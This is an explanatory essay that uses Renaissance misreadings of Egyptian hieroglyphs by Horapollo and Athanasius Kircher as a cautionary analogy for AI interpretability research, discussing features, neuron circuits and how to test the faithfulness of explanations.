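# Misread hieroglyphs as a warning for AI interpretability: Horapollo, Kircher and the need for a verified key

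## What do misread hieroglyphs have to do with explanations of neural networks?

Hieroglyphs are the picture-like signs in which Egyptians wrote their language from about 3000 BC until late antiquity. For some fourteen centuries after the last people able to read them had died, scholars explained the signs, usually as symbols of religious and philosophical wisdom, and were mostly wrong. Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. Its researchers also propose meanings for a mass of signs that nobody wrote for them to read, and people have begun to act on those meanings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had turned from seeking a complete account of how networks work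 to monitoring models and finding out why they misbehave.

In this report, a *reading* is a claimed meaning for a sign or text, or a claimed explanation of part of a network. A *key* is independent evidence of whether a reading is right, such as the same text in a language people already know.

### How the script works

Many hieroglyphs stand for sounds, although they look like pictures of ideas. Wildish (2012), in *Hieroglyphic Semantics in Late Antiquity*, sets out the modern account before turning to the ancient theories. A phonogram stands for one, two or three consonants (scribes left out the vowels). A logogram stands for a whole word, such as a sun disc followed by a short stroke for "sun". A determinative has no sound and shows what kind of thing the preceding word names. For example, a house sign follows the word for "street".

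A single word can mix these. The consonants of the Egyptian word for "strong" are n, kh and t, and the standard spelling has five signs:

| Picture | Its job in the word |
| --- | --- |
| ripple of water | the sound n |
| branch | the sounds kh and t |
| placenta | kh again, to confirm the branch |
| loaf of bread | t again, to confirm the branch |
| forearm holding a stick | silent: the word has to do with force |

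Four of the five pictures have nothing to do with strength. Someone who read all five as ideas would have water, wood, birth, bread and force to combine, and could easily produce a maxim such as "strength comes from food and drink, as a child grows in the womb." The maxim is close to the right meaning because the last sign is a determinative, which does mark the sense of the word. Its inventor could therefore study it for years without noticing that the method behind it was wrong.

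The same sign can also have different uses. A drawing of a branch can stand for the word "wood" or only for the sounds kh and t. A newborn hartebeest is used to write the opening sounds of the Egyptian word for "street", which has nothing to do with antelopes. A reader who knows Egyptian can easily tell from context which use is meant, but other readers have only the drawing to work from.

### From the last inscription to Champollion

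The latest dated hieroglyphic inscription, at Philae in southern Egypt, is from AD 394. Horapollo, the likely author of the *Hieroglyphica*, taught in Alexandria in the last third of the fifth century, by Wildish's dating. His book is the only ancient treatise on hieroglyphs to survive complete, and it mixes true meanings with invented reasons for them. Grafton (1993) observes that no Greek whose work survives ever learned to read hieroglyphs. By Horapollo's time, Greek and Roman writers had long supposed that each image expressed a concept naturally, so that a wise person of any nation could work it out. The historian Ammianus Marcellinus, for example, explained that a bee meant a king because a ruler needs both sweetness and a sting.

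The traveller Cristoforo Buondelmonti acquired a manuscript of the *Hieroglyphica* on the Greek island of Andros in 1419. The Greek text was first printed in 1505, and about thirty editions followed. Athanasius Kircher, a Jesuit scholar in Rome, was the most ambitious of those who read hieroglyphs as symbols. He published a volume on a single obelisk in 1650 and then the huge *Egyptian Oedipus*. Its first volume is dated 1652, but Stolzenberg (2013), in *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx*, dates the work's publication to 1655, after more than two decades of labour.

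In July 1799 French soldiers in Egypt found the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in hieroglyphs, in a later Egyptian script called demotic, and in Greek. The stone gave scholars a key, but it was 23 years before Jean-François Champollion showed, in a letter of 1822, that hieroglyphs spelled the names of Greek and Roman rulers by sound. Champollion said he was certain that texts from long before the Greeks arrived used the same sound-signs. He demonstrated this two years later in a book that an essay in the London Review of Books (2023) calls the true start of modern Egyptology.

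### What researchers try to read in a network

A language model takes in words and puts out words. In between, it works with long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the model can see all of these numbers, but not what they mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that activations, as raw numbers, "are opaque to a human reader".

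Researchers divide this mass into units in more than one way. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation for each piece of input. A feature is a pattern that may span many neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define it in *Unboxing the Black Box* as a direction in the space of activations. If the activations of one layer are a list of numbers **x**, and the feature is a list **v** of the same length, then **x** · **v**, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how strongly the feature is present. If **v** has only one nonzero entry, the feature is a single neuron. Their example of a feature is a curve detector in a vision model, which responds to images that contain a curve.

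A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cases like it persuaded much of the field that neurons don't match features one to one, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large set. But in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own standard evidence and that neurons are legible after all. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supported this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with descriptions of neurons in language models. Researchers therefore still disagree about which parts of a network to read as signs, as well as about what the signs mean.

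A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a particular computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits made of neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is"), about a hundred neurons were enough to control what the model did. They also studied two-step questions like "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?"

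A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers "Austin". It might have a direct association from Dallas to Austin, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The answer alone doesn't show which mechanism the model used; a mechanistic explanation adds that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a mechanistic explanation must be causal, with no gaps between input and output, and that evidence must be able to refute it.

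Arora and colleagues had causal evidence of this sort. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step, from a city to its state, and they could change the model's output by changing those neurons. The two-step account predicts this effect, but the direct association does not.

### The comparison as an argument

Interpretability researchers have long explained their work by analogy, most often to reverse engineering. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable. The comparison is encouraging because engineers do succeed in reverse engineering programs.

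*The Hittite problem*, a blog post by Aryaman Arora (2023), later the first author of the circuit study, comes closest to an analogy with ancient writing. It casts the researcher as a Hittite spy who can tamper with every message that enters the Hurrian government and watch every decision that comes out, but cannot decrypt the officials' letters to one another. The spy might train a classifier to predict decisions from the encrypted letters. Interpretability researchers call such a classifier a probe, and Arora objects that it reveals only what information *could* be used. To learn what the government does use, the spy has to interfere, for instance by swapping today's letter for an old one and seeing whether the grain still arrives. The analogy illustrates the difference between observing and intervening well, but it differs from Kircher's case because the spy knows that he cannot read the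 letters, while Kircher thought he could read the obelisks.

That second predicament is closer to the subject of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its warning from neuroscience, where a statistical demonstration once turned up apparent brain activity in a dead fish. Its counterpart in AI is an apparently significant explanation of a network whose weights are random. Nobody seems to have made the comparison with misread hieroglyphs in print, so it has to be put together from two literatures, the history of Egyptology and the methodology of interpretability, that have grown up apart. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

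1. **Opaque signs.** Nobody can tell what the signs mean by inspecting them.
2. **A plausible theory.** Readers have a reasonable-looking theory of what kind of thing the signs are.
3. **Fluent readings.** With the theory in hand, they can produce a coherent reading of almost any sign or text.
4. **No independent test.** They have no key, so their wrong readings look just like their right ones.
5. **Confident error.** So they come to hold wrong readings with confidence.

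The conclusion does not strictly follow, because the plausible theory might be true, and then many of the fluent readings would be true as well. It follows only that the readers would be just as confident if the theory were false. To conclude that they are wrong, we need the further premise that the theory is false, or at least that plausible theories about opaque signs often are.

Kircher and Champollion both had a theory of hieroglyphs, so having a theory is not itself a mistake. Winand (2022), in *Athanasius Kircher's interpretation of hieroglyphs*, traces Kircher's speculations to his refusal to accept that the script recorded the Egyptian language, whereas Champollion held that it did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers cannot work without some theory either. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, is already committed to the view that features are rarely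 active and lie along directions.

Fluency is more worrying because it is easily mistaken for evidence. *Reading the Rosetta Stone*, a chapter from Andrew Robinson's biography of the English polymath Thomas Young, recounts how Kircher turned a king's name into a long sentence about the protection of Osiris. Young remarked drily that Kircher's method succeeded equally well from either end of a line. If a method works just as well on reversed text, the text does little to constrain the result. For any technique that returns a sensible-sounding description for every activation, it is worth asking how much the activation constrains the description.

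The fourth premise of the comparison is the easiest to attack. Kircher could not recarve an obelisk and watch how an ancient Egyptian reacted, but interpretability researchers can do something very similar. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can alter a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. So the field does have tests, though a given reading may still be untested, or the tests so far may have had results that a rival reading would also predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the stronger claim that, for common questions in the field, the record of a network's computations is not enough to identify a single explanation.

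It is also unclear what makes an explanation of a neural network wrong. A reading of a hieroglyph is wrong if it misses what the scribe meant, but nobody meant anything by a neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that the network's own step-by-step computation gives the explanation something to match, which seems right but incomplete. But they also grant that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purpose of the person who wants it, in a way that the correct reading of a pharaoh's name does not. A slightly wrong explanation may be good enough for steering the network but not for certifying it as safe.

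The argument has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form concludes only that confident error of this kind is possible. One historical case is enough to show that, and the misreading of hieroglyphs is an impressive one because it lasted so long and was made by such learned people. Few interpretability researchers would disagree. But the weak form applies to any science with hard-to-read data, and it doesn't help researchers work out where to look for mistakes.

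The strong form of the conclusion is that such errors are *likely* and will be of predictable kinds. For example, readers will mistake a sign with a mundane function for one that stands for an idea, find deep thoughts in a routine text, or reach a correct meaning and give a false reason for it. This claim is much riskier, because hieroglyphs may have been an unlucky case. They are recognisable pictures from a country with a reputation for secret wisdom, and readers of other lost scripts may have done better. If the strong form is right, the mistakes that researchers have already caught in their own explanations of networks should be largely of these kinds. If most are of other kinds, such as flukes from running thousands of statistical tests, then the history of hieroglyphs is a poor guide to where the remaining mistakes are.

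## How could Horapollo be right about a sign and wrong about the reason?

The *Hieroglyphica* consists of 189 short entries, 70 in Book I and 119 in Book II. Most give a sign, its meaning, and a reason why the Egyptians chose that sign. The original text had no pictures. Horapollo names each image in a few words, such as "a hare" or "the tail of a crocodile". Studiolum's *Horapollo*, an online guide to the book, lists a French edition of 1543 as the first with illustrations.

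A surprising number of the meanings are right. The reasons are another matter.

### Three correct entries

Horapollo writes in *The Hieroglyphica* that the Egyptians drew a goose for "son" because geese are so fond of their young. He says that when hunters chase a family of geese, both parents give themselves up to save the goslings. Scribes did write "son" with a water bird, which Wildish identifies as a pintail duck, but they chose it for the sound of its name. The word for "son" had two consonants, an s and a catch in the throat, and the duck's name began with the same two.

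Horapollo says a vulture means "mother" because there are no male vultures and the females conceive by the north wind. He is again right about the meaning but wrong about the reason. *The invention of hieroglyphs* (Leal, 2014) explains that the sign works because the Egyptian words for "vulture" and "mother" were both *mwt*, or close enough to it. Leal compares this to drawing a bee for the verb "be".

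In the third entry, Horapollo claims that a hare means "open" because a hare always has its eyes open. The hare actually stands for the consonants w and n, and *wn* was the Egyptian word for "open".

### What the false reason costs

Two students could both know that a hare means "open", one because they learned Horapollo's reason and the other because they learned the sound. If a teacher shows them the word "open", they give the same answer, so the teacher can't tell which of them understands the script.

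The two students would read a new inscription differently. The hare also appears in the Egyptian words for "hurry", "fault" and "exist", which have nothing to do with hares or with opening. Leal lists about ten words that contain the sounds *wn*, and scribes told them apart by adding different determinatives. The student who knows the sound can use the determinative to pick the right word, while the student who knows about the hare's eyes has to connect "fault" with opening and will probably find a way, such as treating a fault as an opening in a person's character.

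The water bird causes the same trouble. In the word for "pintail duck" it is a silent determinative, and Leal notes that scribes also put a goose, which looks much the same, after the names of many other birds. A reader who knows only that a goose means "son" will wrongly read "son" throughout a list of poultry. But scribes wrote the royal title "Son of Ra" with the duck and a sun disc, so he would read "son" correctly there. He would naturally take that as further evidence that the sign means "son" because geese love their children.

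A *label* can correctly give a sign's meaning in the cases someone has already seen without identifying the *mechanism*, which explains how the sign comes to have that meaning and therefore how it will function in other Egyptian words. The difference matters equally for the labels that researchers give to neurons.

Horapollo had some evidence that sound mattered. In one entry he says that a hawk means the soul because of its Egyptian name, *baieth*, which he divides into *bai*, "soul", and *eth*, "heart". This should have made him doubt his symbolic theory, and he could have asked whether other signs also worked through their names. Instead he interprets the name symbolically, as a soul enshrined in a heart, and adds that the hawk drinks blood, which also sustains the soul.

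Some of his reasons are roughly true, which makes the false ones harder to spot. Horapollo says that a baboon can mean anger because it is exceptionally hot-tempered, and that a crocodile can mean a rapacious man. Scribes did use a monkey as a determinative for anger and a crocodile for greed, and Leal treats both as metaphors: angry like a monkey, greedy as a crocodile. So some determinatives do express a quality of the thing they show. Horapollo's mistake was to explain nearly every sign this way, and his entry on the baboon's temper looks just like his mistaken one on the hare's eyes.

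### Ten meanings for a vulture

"Mother" is only the first of the meanings that Horapollo gives for the vulture. There are ten in all, and he finds a reason for each:

| Meaning | Horapollo's reason |
| --- | --- |
| mother | there are no male vultures |
| vision | it sees more keenly than any other creature |
| boundary | it settles on a battlefield seven days before the battle |
| foreknowledge | it watches the army that is going to lose |
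| year | it spends 120 days pregnant, 120 raising its young, 120 on itself and 5 conceiving |
| compassionate person | if food runs out, it opens its own thigh and feeds its young on the blood |
| heaven | heaven is female, because it gives birth to the sun, moon and stars |
| Athena | she presides over the upper half of heaven |
| Hera | she presides over the lower half |
| two drachmas | this is the Egyptian unit of money, and a unit is the mother of all numbers |

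Whether or not the other nine meanings are right, the table shows how easily such a list grows. A sign that works by sound can only be used for words that sound alike, but a sign that works by resemblance can have as many meanings as the animal has properties, and ancient writers on nature readily supplied more properties. One meaning can also lead to another, as when "mother" leads to the number one, and the number one to a sum of money.

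In the entry on compassion, Horapollo admits that compassion seems to some people the quality furthest from a vulture's nature, since the bird preys on everything. He then uses the story about the thigh to turn this apparent counterexample into one more confirmation.

Horapollo says the hawk means both height and lowness, because it alone flies straight up and it alone drops straight down. Leal also gives an explanation for "height" based on sound. The falcon stood for the god Horus, whose name shared its consonants with the word for "above". "Height" is therefore probably another right label with a wrong mechanism. But Horapollo's kind of reasoning gives very little support to either meaning, because it can derive opposite meanings from the same bird.

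### How much of the book is genuine

The usual estimate is that all of Book I and about a third of Book II rest on real hieroglyphs. Studiolum credits this to "modern-day Egyptology" without naming anyone. The figure for Book II probably comes from the French translation and commentary that Baudouin van de Walle and Joseph Vergote published in 1943. Wildish reports their argument that the first thirty entries of Book II and the last two may belong to the original work, because these too show knowledge of Egyptian material. That is 32 of 119 entries, closer to a quarter than a third. For Book I, Wildish says only that "many" of the signs have genuine Egyptian antecedents. Even on the more generous estimate, a little over half of the 189 entries start from a real sign, and Horapollo may still give a real sign the wrong meaning.

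The rest of Book II seems to be the work of an editor named Philip, who says in its introduction that he added material from other writings. Wildish sees evidence of the change in the number of meanings per sign, since Book I has 113 meanings for 70 signs and Book II has 127 for 116. He argues that the writer of Book I had to accept existing signs and meanings and make the zoology fit, while Philip could start from a fact about an animal and invent a sign to suit it.

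As a result, the invented entries are often the more persuasive ones. Most of the first thirty entries in Book II give no reason for a sign's meaning. For example, a finger means a man's stomach, and an ear means a future act. The entries after them come with tidy stories, such as that a black dove means a woman who stays a widow until death, because the bird never takes a second mate. A reader who trusted the entries that made the most sense would have preferred Philip's additions to the older material.

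Horapollo's 1840 English translator, Alexander Turner Cory, suspected that Philip also wrote the reasons in Book I. Others think Horapollo wrote them. Either way, the simplest explanation of the correct entries is that a list of signs and meanings, or part of one, survived after people had forgotten how the script worked, and that someone who valued the list filled in the missing explanations using the Greek natural history he knew.

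### Why Renaissance readers trusted it

By 1554 people could read the book in Latin, French, Italian and German as well as in Greek. Its readers were not simply credulous. Filippo Fasanini, who translated it into Latin in 1517, described how to check it. In a passage quoted in Grafton's *Foreword* to an English translation (1993), he says that anyone who had learned the nature of each animal "from Aristotle and others" could work out what the signs meant.

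A sceptic who followed this advice would often have found Horapollo's animals behaving as he said, but the check was circular. According to Studiolum, Francesco Sbordone's 1940 edition showed that even the most fantastic explanations go back to ancient writers. Agreement between Horapollo and the naturalists therefore showed that he, or Philip, had read them. It could not serve as a key to the signs because it did not show what an Egyptian scribe had meant.

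Studiolum quotes the French edition of 1543, the Italian of 1547 and the German of 1554, all of which turn Horapollo's hawk into an eagle. Little else in the entry had to change, because the eagle also stares at the sun, flies straight up, drops straight down and drinks blood. Replacing the falcon would ruin a spelling that depended on the name of Horus, but Horapollo's reasons still fit because they had never depended on which bird the Egyptians drew.

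People also began to write in hieroglyphs of their own. The architect Leon Battista Alberti thought hieroglyphs were a universal language that could never be lost, since anyone could decode it. He put wind-filled sails on two buildings in Florence, which Grafton describes as a message about the power of fortune. Albrecht Dürer's enormous woodcut arch for the Emperor Maximilian includes a statement about kingship assembled from Horapollo, image by image. Viewers who knew the *Hieroglyphica* could presumably read messages in this Renaissance code correctly, because the people who composed them had used the same book.

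Scholars also enlarged the *Hieroglyphica*. In his commentary, first printed in 1556, Pierio Valeriano surrounded Horapollo's brief notes with every parallel he could find in Greek and Roman literature and art. The French edition of 1543 had an appendix of ten "additional hieroglyphics", and Studiolum traces some of them to the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, an Italian romance printed in 1499. Readers eventually noticed Greek and Latin material in the *Hieroglyphica* itself, but Grafton remarks that even this did not destroy its authority. By then a great deal of art and learning relied on the book, and the beauty of most of that work did not depend on whether the entries were true.

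### Is decipherment the wrong standard?

Wildish thinks that modern critics have misjudged Horapollo by treating him as a failed Champollion. Horapollo's family moved among the Neoplatonists, pagan philosophers who held that visible things are images of higher causes that only the mind can grasp. Wildish argues that the *Hieroglyphica* follows their method of interpretation, which moves from the thing in the picture to a concept and from the concept to a cause. The entry for "universe", for example, is closer to a meditation on a picture than to a dictionary entry. The picture is of a serpent eating its own tail. Its scales are the stars, its yearly change of skin is the renewal of the year, and its eating of itself stands for the return of all things to what they came from.

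The defence also covers Horapollo's mistakes about animals. He says that a lion's head means "watchful" because lions sleep with their eyes open, which they don't. Wildish replies that the story explains why a lion suits the meaning, and that the sign would keep its meaning if the story were false. He compares it to a picture of a cat landing on its feet. Cats don't always land on their feet, but everyone knows the saying that they do, so the picture can still stand for balance.

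This argument has some merit. In a passage that Wildish quotes, Champollion thought the book had more to do with symbolic images in carved reliefs than with writing proper, and blamed its vague title for the confusion. If he was right, Horapollo was writing about a different subject rather than failing to explain Egyptian spelling. Wildish concedes that the evidence is not enough to show that the work is specifically Neoplatonic, and that Horapollo never interprets an actual inscription.

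But Horapollo does make claims about the Egyptian scribes' motives. He keeps saying what "they" draw and why, and says that they "were induced" to use the vulture for compassion by its care for its young. For the goose, the vulture and the hare, these claims are wrong. The comparison with the cat doesn't justify them, because it assumes that we already know what the picture means. A false reason is harmless while a list supplies the meaning, but a reader facing an unfamiliar inscription has no list and must use the reason to get from the picture to the meaning. Kircher and others later used Horapollo's book this way, whatever he intended, and for that purpose decipherment is the right standard.

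## How did Kircher turn a king's titles into theology?

Unlike most Renaissance admirers of the *Hieroglyphica*, who kept away from real Egyptian monuments, Kircher studied them closely. He thought it useless to try to decipher hieroglyphs until he had collected as many inscriptions as he could and read everything ancient writers had reported about Egypt, from its climate to its religion. Winand grants that this plan ought to have inspired confidence.

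Around 1647, Pope Innocent X decided to put up a broken obelisk outside his family's palace on the Piazza Navona in Rome. He put Kircher in charge of the fragments and asked him to explain their inscriptions. Some pieces were still missing, and Kircher correctly predicted what they would look like, which his contemporaries found almost miraculous. Beinlich, in *Athanasius Kircher und die Kenntnis vom Alten Ägypten* (2002), attributes this to Kircher's skill at recognising sequences of signs, which let him fill in the gaps. Someone who knew no Latin could do the same for a damaged row of Roman gravestones. The prediction did not depend on Kircher's theory of what the signs meant, so its success did not support the theory, though it must have looked like a triumphant test to everyone present.

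### A theme before a translation

Kircher published his explanation of the stone in 1650 as *Pamphilian Obelisk*, named after the pope's family. He held that an interpreter must settle an obelisk's theme before reading its signs. He defined a hieroglyph as a symbol, carved in stone, of a sacred thing, which left few themes to choose from. He wrote that the Egyptians had used these symbols for the nature of God, the ranks of angels and spirits, and sacred rites, and that many people wrongly supposed they were used for history or the praise of kings.

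Kircher announced that the theme of the Piazza Navona obelisk was a threefold divine power called Hemphta, which acts on the world through lesser spirits, or genii. He was delighted that a pagan monument came so close to the Christian Trinity, and he explained the resemblance by his belief that scraps of God's revelation to Adam had survived among every people. Winand remarks in *Les hiéroglyphes égyptiens après Kircher* (2021) that, because of this belief, Kircher knew in advance what he had to look for and find in Egyptian texts.

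He then cut the inscriptions into 24 blocks, six to a side, which he called schematisms. He gave no reason for the size of the blocks, and the cuts often separate words that belong together. The fifth block ends with the preposition "to", and the sixth begins with its object, "the rays of the sun".

The topmost block on each side is a picture, not writing. On the side where Kircher began, it shows a king's coronation, with the goddesses Isis and Nephthys beside him and a winged sun above. Kircher interpreted the winged sun, with its disc, snakes and wings, as one god with three powers. He had some reason to look for symbolism here, since the Egyptians did give such scenes symbolic meanings, but he mistakenly made no distinction between the scene and the text below it.

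### From signs to sentences

Kircher replaced each sign in a text with a symbolic value and joined the resulting nouns with verbs of his own. Beinlich follows him through one of the commonest formulas in Egyptian, "words spoken by Osiris":

| Sign | What it does in Egyptian | Kircher's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| snake | the sound dj | life |
| wooden staff | the sounds m and d | a club, so "to rule" |
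| reed leaf | the sound i | Typhon, the enemy of Osiris |
| ripple of water | the sound n | water |
| eye | helps to spell "Osiris" | watchfulness |
| divine emblem | silent: the name is a god's | the god Anubis |
| throne | helps to spell "Osiris" | altar |

Kircher read the signs to mean that after the defeat of Typhon, the life of things is the moisture of nature, through the watchfulness of Anubis and following sacrifices. Each noun corresponds to a sign, but the reader has to supply all the grammar, even the "is". Winand considers this one of the worst consequences of the symbolic method. Once people had separated the writing from any particular language, they could read it in their own and combine the signs almost as they liked.

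Kircher arrived at these values in different ways. An eye suggests watchfulness to almost anyone. Anubis, the jackal-headed god, appears in his reading because he confused the divine emblem with a different sign, a staff with a jackal's head. Following Horapollo, Kircher derived the Coptic letter Z from a drawing of a snake that signified life, then identified this snake with the one on the monuments.

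Beinlich gives this account partly to defend Kircher against the common charge that he simply let his imagination run free. Anyone who has learned Kircher's values can recognise them throughout his translations and even produce new translations in the same way. Beinlich (2020), in *Zu Adolf Ermans Kritik*, connects this image of Kircher in popular books with the criticisms of the German Egyptologist Adolf Erman. The defence is fair, but consistency does not make the translations more likely to be true, because Kircher could have applied his values consistently even if every one of them was wrong.

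The signs on the north side of the obelisk phonetically spell *Autokrator*, the Greek title of the Roman emperors. Kircher read them as symbols and found a statement about Osiris, the creator of fertility, whose power passes from heaven to earth with the help of a divine lion named Mophta. In *Kircher's Egyptology*, Eco compares this with the reading by Champollion, who used Kircher's own engraving and found an emperor's titles, including "Caesar Domitian Augustus". Kircher wrote many pages about the mystical properties of the lion, which Champollion read as the letter L.

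### The fifth block

Kircher numbered the signs in an engraving printed beside his translations and repeated the numbers in the Latin, so a reader can see which sign produced which phrase. Winand uses these numbers to analyze the fifth block.

The engraving is fairly accurate, but Kircher divided the signs wrongly. He split a single bird sign into two, numbers 2 and 4. He then treated number 2 as the same bird as number 9, a different sign, and read both as a "lunar genius". He also split the sign for a gateway into two and left out one small sign.

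Sign 24 shows the sky goddess Nut, stretched out as she appears on temple ceilings. It probably stands for the word "sky" here, in a phrase about a name higher than the vault of the sky. Kircher saw an altar with a person lying across it, whose hands and feet he took to represent the gate of the world. He also saw two letters, O and C, inside the altar.

Kircher turned to Coptic to explain the letters. Coptic is the last form of the Egyptian language, and Egyptian Christians wrote it in a mainly Greek alphabet. Coptic scribes shortened the word for "Lord" to two letters and marked the abbreviation with a line above them. The first letter looks rather like an O, and the second, an S, is shaped like a C. Kircher mistook the first for an O and overlooked the line. This gave him a name of God that he thought was also a picture of the sun and the moon.

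A sign just above the goddess looked to Kircher like the Coptic letter *ti*, which resembles a cross. That letter is the second half of another abbreviation, for "God", and he read the sign as "God" even though the first half was nowhere on the stone. Having found two divine names, one above the other, he translated this small group of signs as a long prayer in which worshippers ask the supreme power to pour down on them the virtue of Osiris and Isis, "that is, the Sun and the Moon".

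In Winand's translation of the whole block, which is much shorter than Kircher's, all that exists and does not exist is flooded with someone's activity; he is brilliant in counsel in everything he does; his name is higher than the vault of heaven, and his glory reaches the rays of the sun. This reads like conventional praise of a ruler. In Kircher's version, the lunar genius opens the gate of the world and makes things grow with an inflow of sacred moisture. A solar genius brings down the upper waters with the help of a holy tablet and a statue of Mophta. Instructions for a ritual follow, with one statue shaped like a looped cross and another like an altar.

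The Egyptian text and Kircher's translation both mention a heaven, a sun and something that overflows, but the Egyptian uses these words to praise one man, while Kircher uses them to describe how the universe works. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence for a translation, especially when the translator has favourite subjects and can interpret the text freely.

Kircher did much the same with the obelisk now in the garden of the Villa Celimontana in Rome. Its text contains little except the names and titles of Ramesses II, who ruled in the thirteenth century BC. Translating them into English takes about twenty words, but Kircher's version, in the English that Stolzenberg prints, runs to more than two hundred. In his reading, Osiris flows down through three successive worlds, and hostile powers may obstruct the spirit who serves him. A sacred tablet offers protection, but Isis must also help, because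 her dryness moderates the moisture of another god, Mendes.

### Too many agreeing witnesses

Kircher supported the values he assigned to hieroglyphs with parallels from Greek philosophers, Jewish and Arabic mystics, the Bible and the Church Fathers. Their agreement was weak evidence because these traditions were not independent of one another and hardly any were Egyptian.

Kircher relied heavily on the Hermetic writings, supposedly the work of an ancient Egyptian sage named Hermes Trismegistus. Isaac Casaubon had shown in 1614 that they were written in the early Christian era, but Kircher still treated them as ancient. He also borrowed from recent authors without naming them. Mertens and Winand, in *Le médecin et le livre* (2021), studied the chapter of *Egyptian Oedipus* that explains the myth of Isis and Osiris as alchemy. They found that Kircher had often copied the alchemist Michael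 Maier, who had taken nearly all his gods from the Greek historian Diodorus. Much of the chapter's seemingly independent evidence therefore comes from Diodorus.

Kircher's most convenient source was Abenephius, the author of an Arabic treatise on hieroglyphs that Kircher said he possessed. Kircher tends to cite him when an interpretation touches Church doctrine. Abenephius confirms Kircher's reading of the winged sun as the Trinity in almost the same words, and Winand wonders which of them was paraphrasing the other. According to a London Review of Books review of Stolzenberg's *Egyptian Oedipus*, Kircher never managed to produce the treatise.

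Kircher could sometimes have corrected his mistakes by looking at the monuments. One common sign (animal skins, by the modern account) looked to him like three branches tied together with four knots. He explained it as the Egyptian calendar, with three seasons of four months each. This explanation depended on the four knots, but the sign has three on the Lateran obelisk in Rome and none on the obelisk in the Piazza del Popolo.

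### The translation he rejected

One continuous translation of a hieroglyphic text had survived from antiquity. Ammianus, in *The History*, 17.4, copied out part of a Greek version of an obelisk in Rome by a certain Hermapion. It is a list of a king's titles and of the favours that gods have shown him. Much of it resembles the inscription on the Celimontana obelisk, as a comparison with the modern translation shows:

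| Celimontana obelisk | Hermapion, in C. D. Yonge's English |
| --- | --- |
| Horus, strong bull | the mighty Apollo |
| beloved of Maat (truth) | truth-loving |
| chosen of Ra | whom the Sun has chosen |
| son of the Sun, Ramesses II | Ramestes, the immortal son of the Sun |

The Greeks identified Horus with Apollo, and Ra is the sun. Someone who couldn't read hieroglyphs but guessed from Hermapion's translation that the next obelisk would have a similar inscription would have come far closer to the meaning of the Celimontana text than Kircher did.

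Kircher printed the passage in 1650, in Greek and Latin, in order to refute it. He argued that obelisks could not have recorded what kings did, because hieroglyphic doctrine was remote from ordinary understanding. Herodotus, Diodorus and Pliny mentioned inscriptions about kings, but he said they never placed them on obelisks. In his view, such records belonged on pyramids and other monuments, in everyday script. Ammianus contradicts this in the same chapter, where he writes that kings put up obelisks after victories or in times of prosperity, and that the carvings preserve the memory of their exploits.

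Kircher also tried to match Hermapion's translation to the obelisk. He asked where King Ramesses, Apollo and Vulcan were among its oxen, arms and eagles. This was a sensible test, and the translation failed it only because Kircher expected to see a picture of each thing it mentioned. He used the symbolic theory to judge the one document that could have counted against that theory. He conceded only that Hermapion might have translated some other monument.

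That concession was defensible, since modern scholars differ over which obelisk Hermapion translated. Winand identifies it as the one now in the Piazza del Popolo, while a note in Perseids' *Res Gestae*, an online edition of Ammianus, attaches the translation to the Lateran obelisk. Without the right stone, nobody could match the Greek phrases to particular signs. Winand calls the text a solid starting point for a decipherment, which may be too generous for individual signs. But Hermapion's version was excellent evidence of what kind of text an obelisk carries, and Kircher was most confident and most wrong on that question.

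Ammianus's text made it easy for Kircher to choose badly. A few paragraphs before the translation, Ammianus explains that each Egyptian character stood for a noun, a verb or a whole idea, and gives the bee and the vulture as examples. Foster's *Bees and Vultures* (2021) argues that he was better informed than people usually suppose. A bee does help to write a royal title, though by its sound, and his reading of the vulture as "nature" probably goes back to a real word for the womb. His short chapter therefore contained a partly correct symbolic theory and a translation that fitted it badly. Renaissance scholars generally kept the theory and dismissed the translation as a crude forgery.

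### What he knew about Coptic

Kircher had better evidence about the language than this suggests. In about 1633 Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc, a French scholar and collector who became his patron, showed him Coptic grammars and word lists that the traveller Pietro della Valle had brought back from Egypt. Kircher took over from Thomas Obicini, the scholar originally chosen to publish them, who had died. His *Prodromus Coptus* of 1636 was the first book in a European language on Coptic and its grammar. He published a fuller grammar and vocabulary in 1643.

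Kircher worked fast and made many mistakes, and according to recent research cited by Winand, some earlier scholars knew Coptic better. But he was right on several large questions. He argued that Coptic was the language of the ancient Egyptians and, after some hesitation, concluded that it did not descend from Greek. He also compared the Lord's Prayer in several Semitic languages and concluded that Coptic was not one of them.

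Knowing Coptic should have helped Kircher with the obelisks, as it later helped Champollion. But Kircher believed that the Egyptians had used two systems side by side, Coptic letters for ordinary business and hieroglyphs for wisdom, so on his view the language was no guide to the sacred signs. He used the shapes of the Coptic letters instead. He thought they were older than the Greek letters and derived them from hieroglyphs, at least seven of them from the postures of an ibis. The monuments didn't supply the hieroglyphs he needed, so he constructed twenty of his own, drawing on Horapollo.

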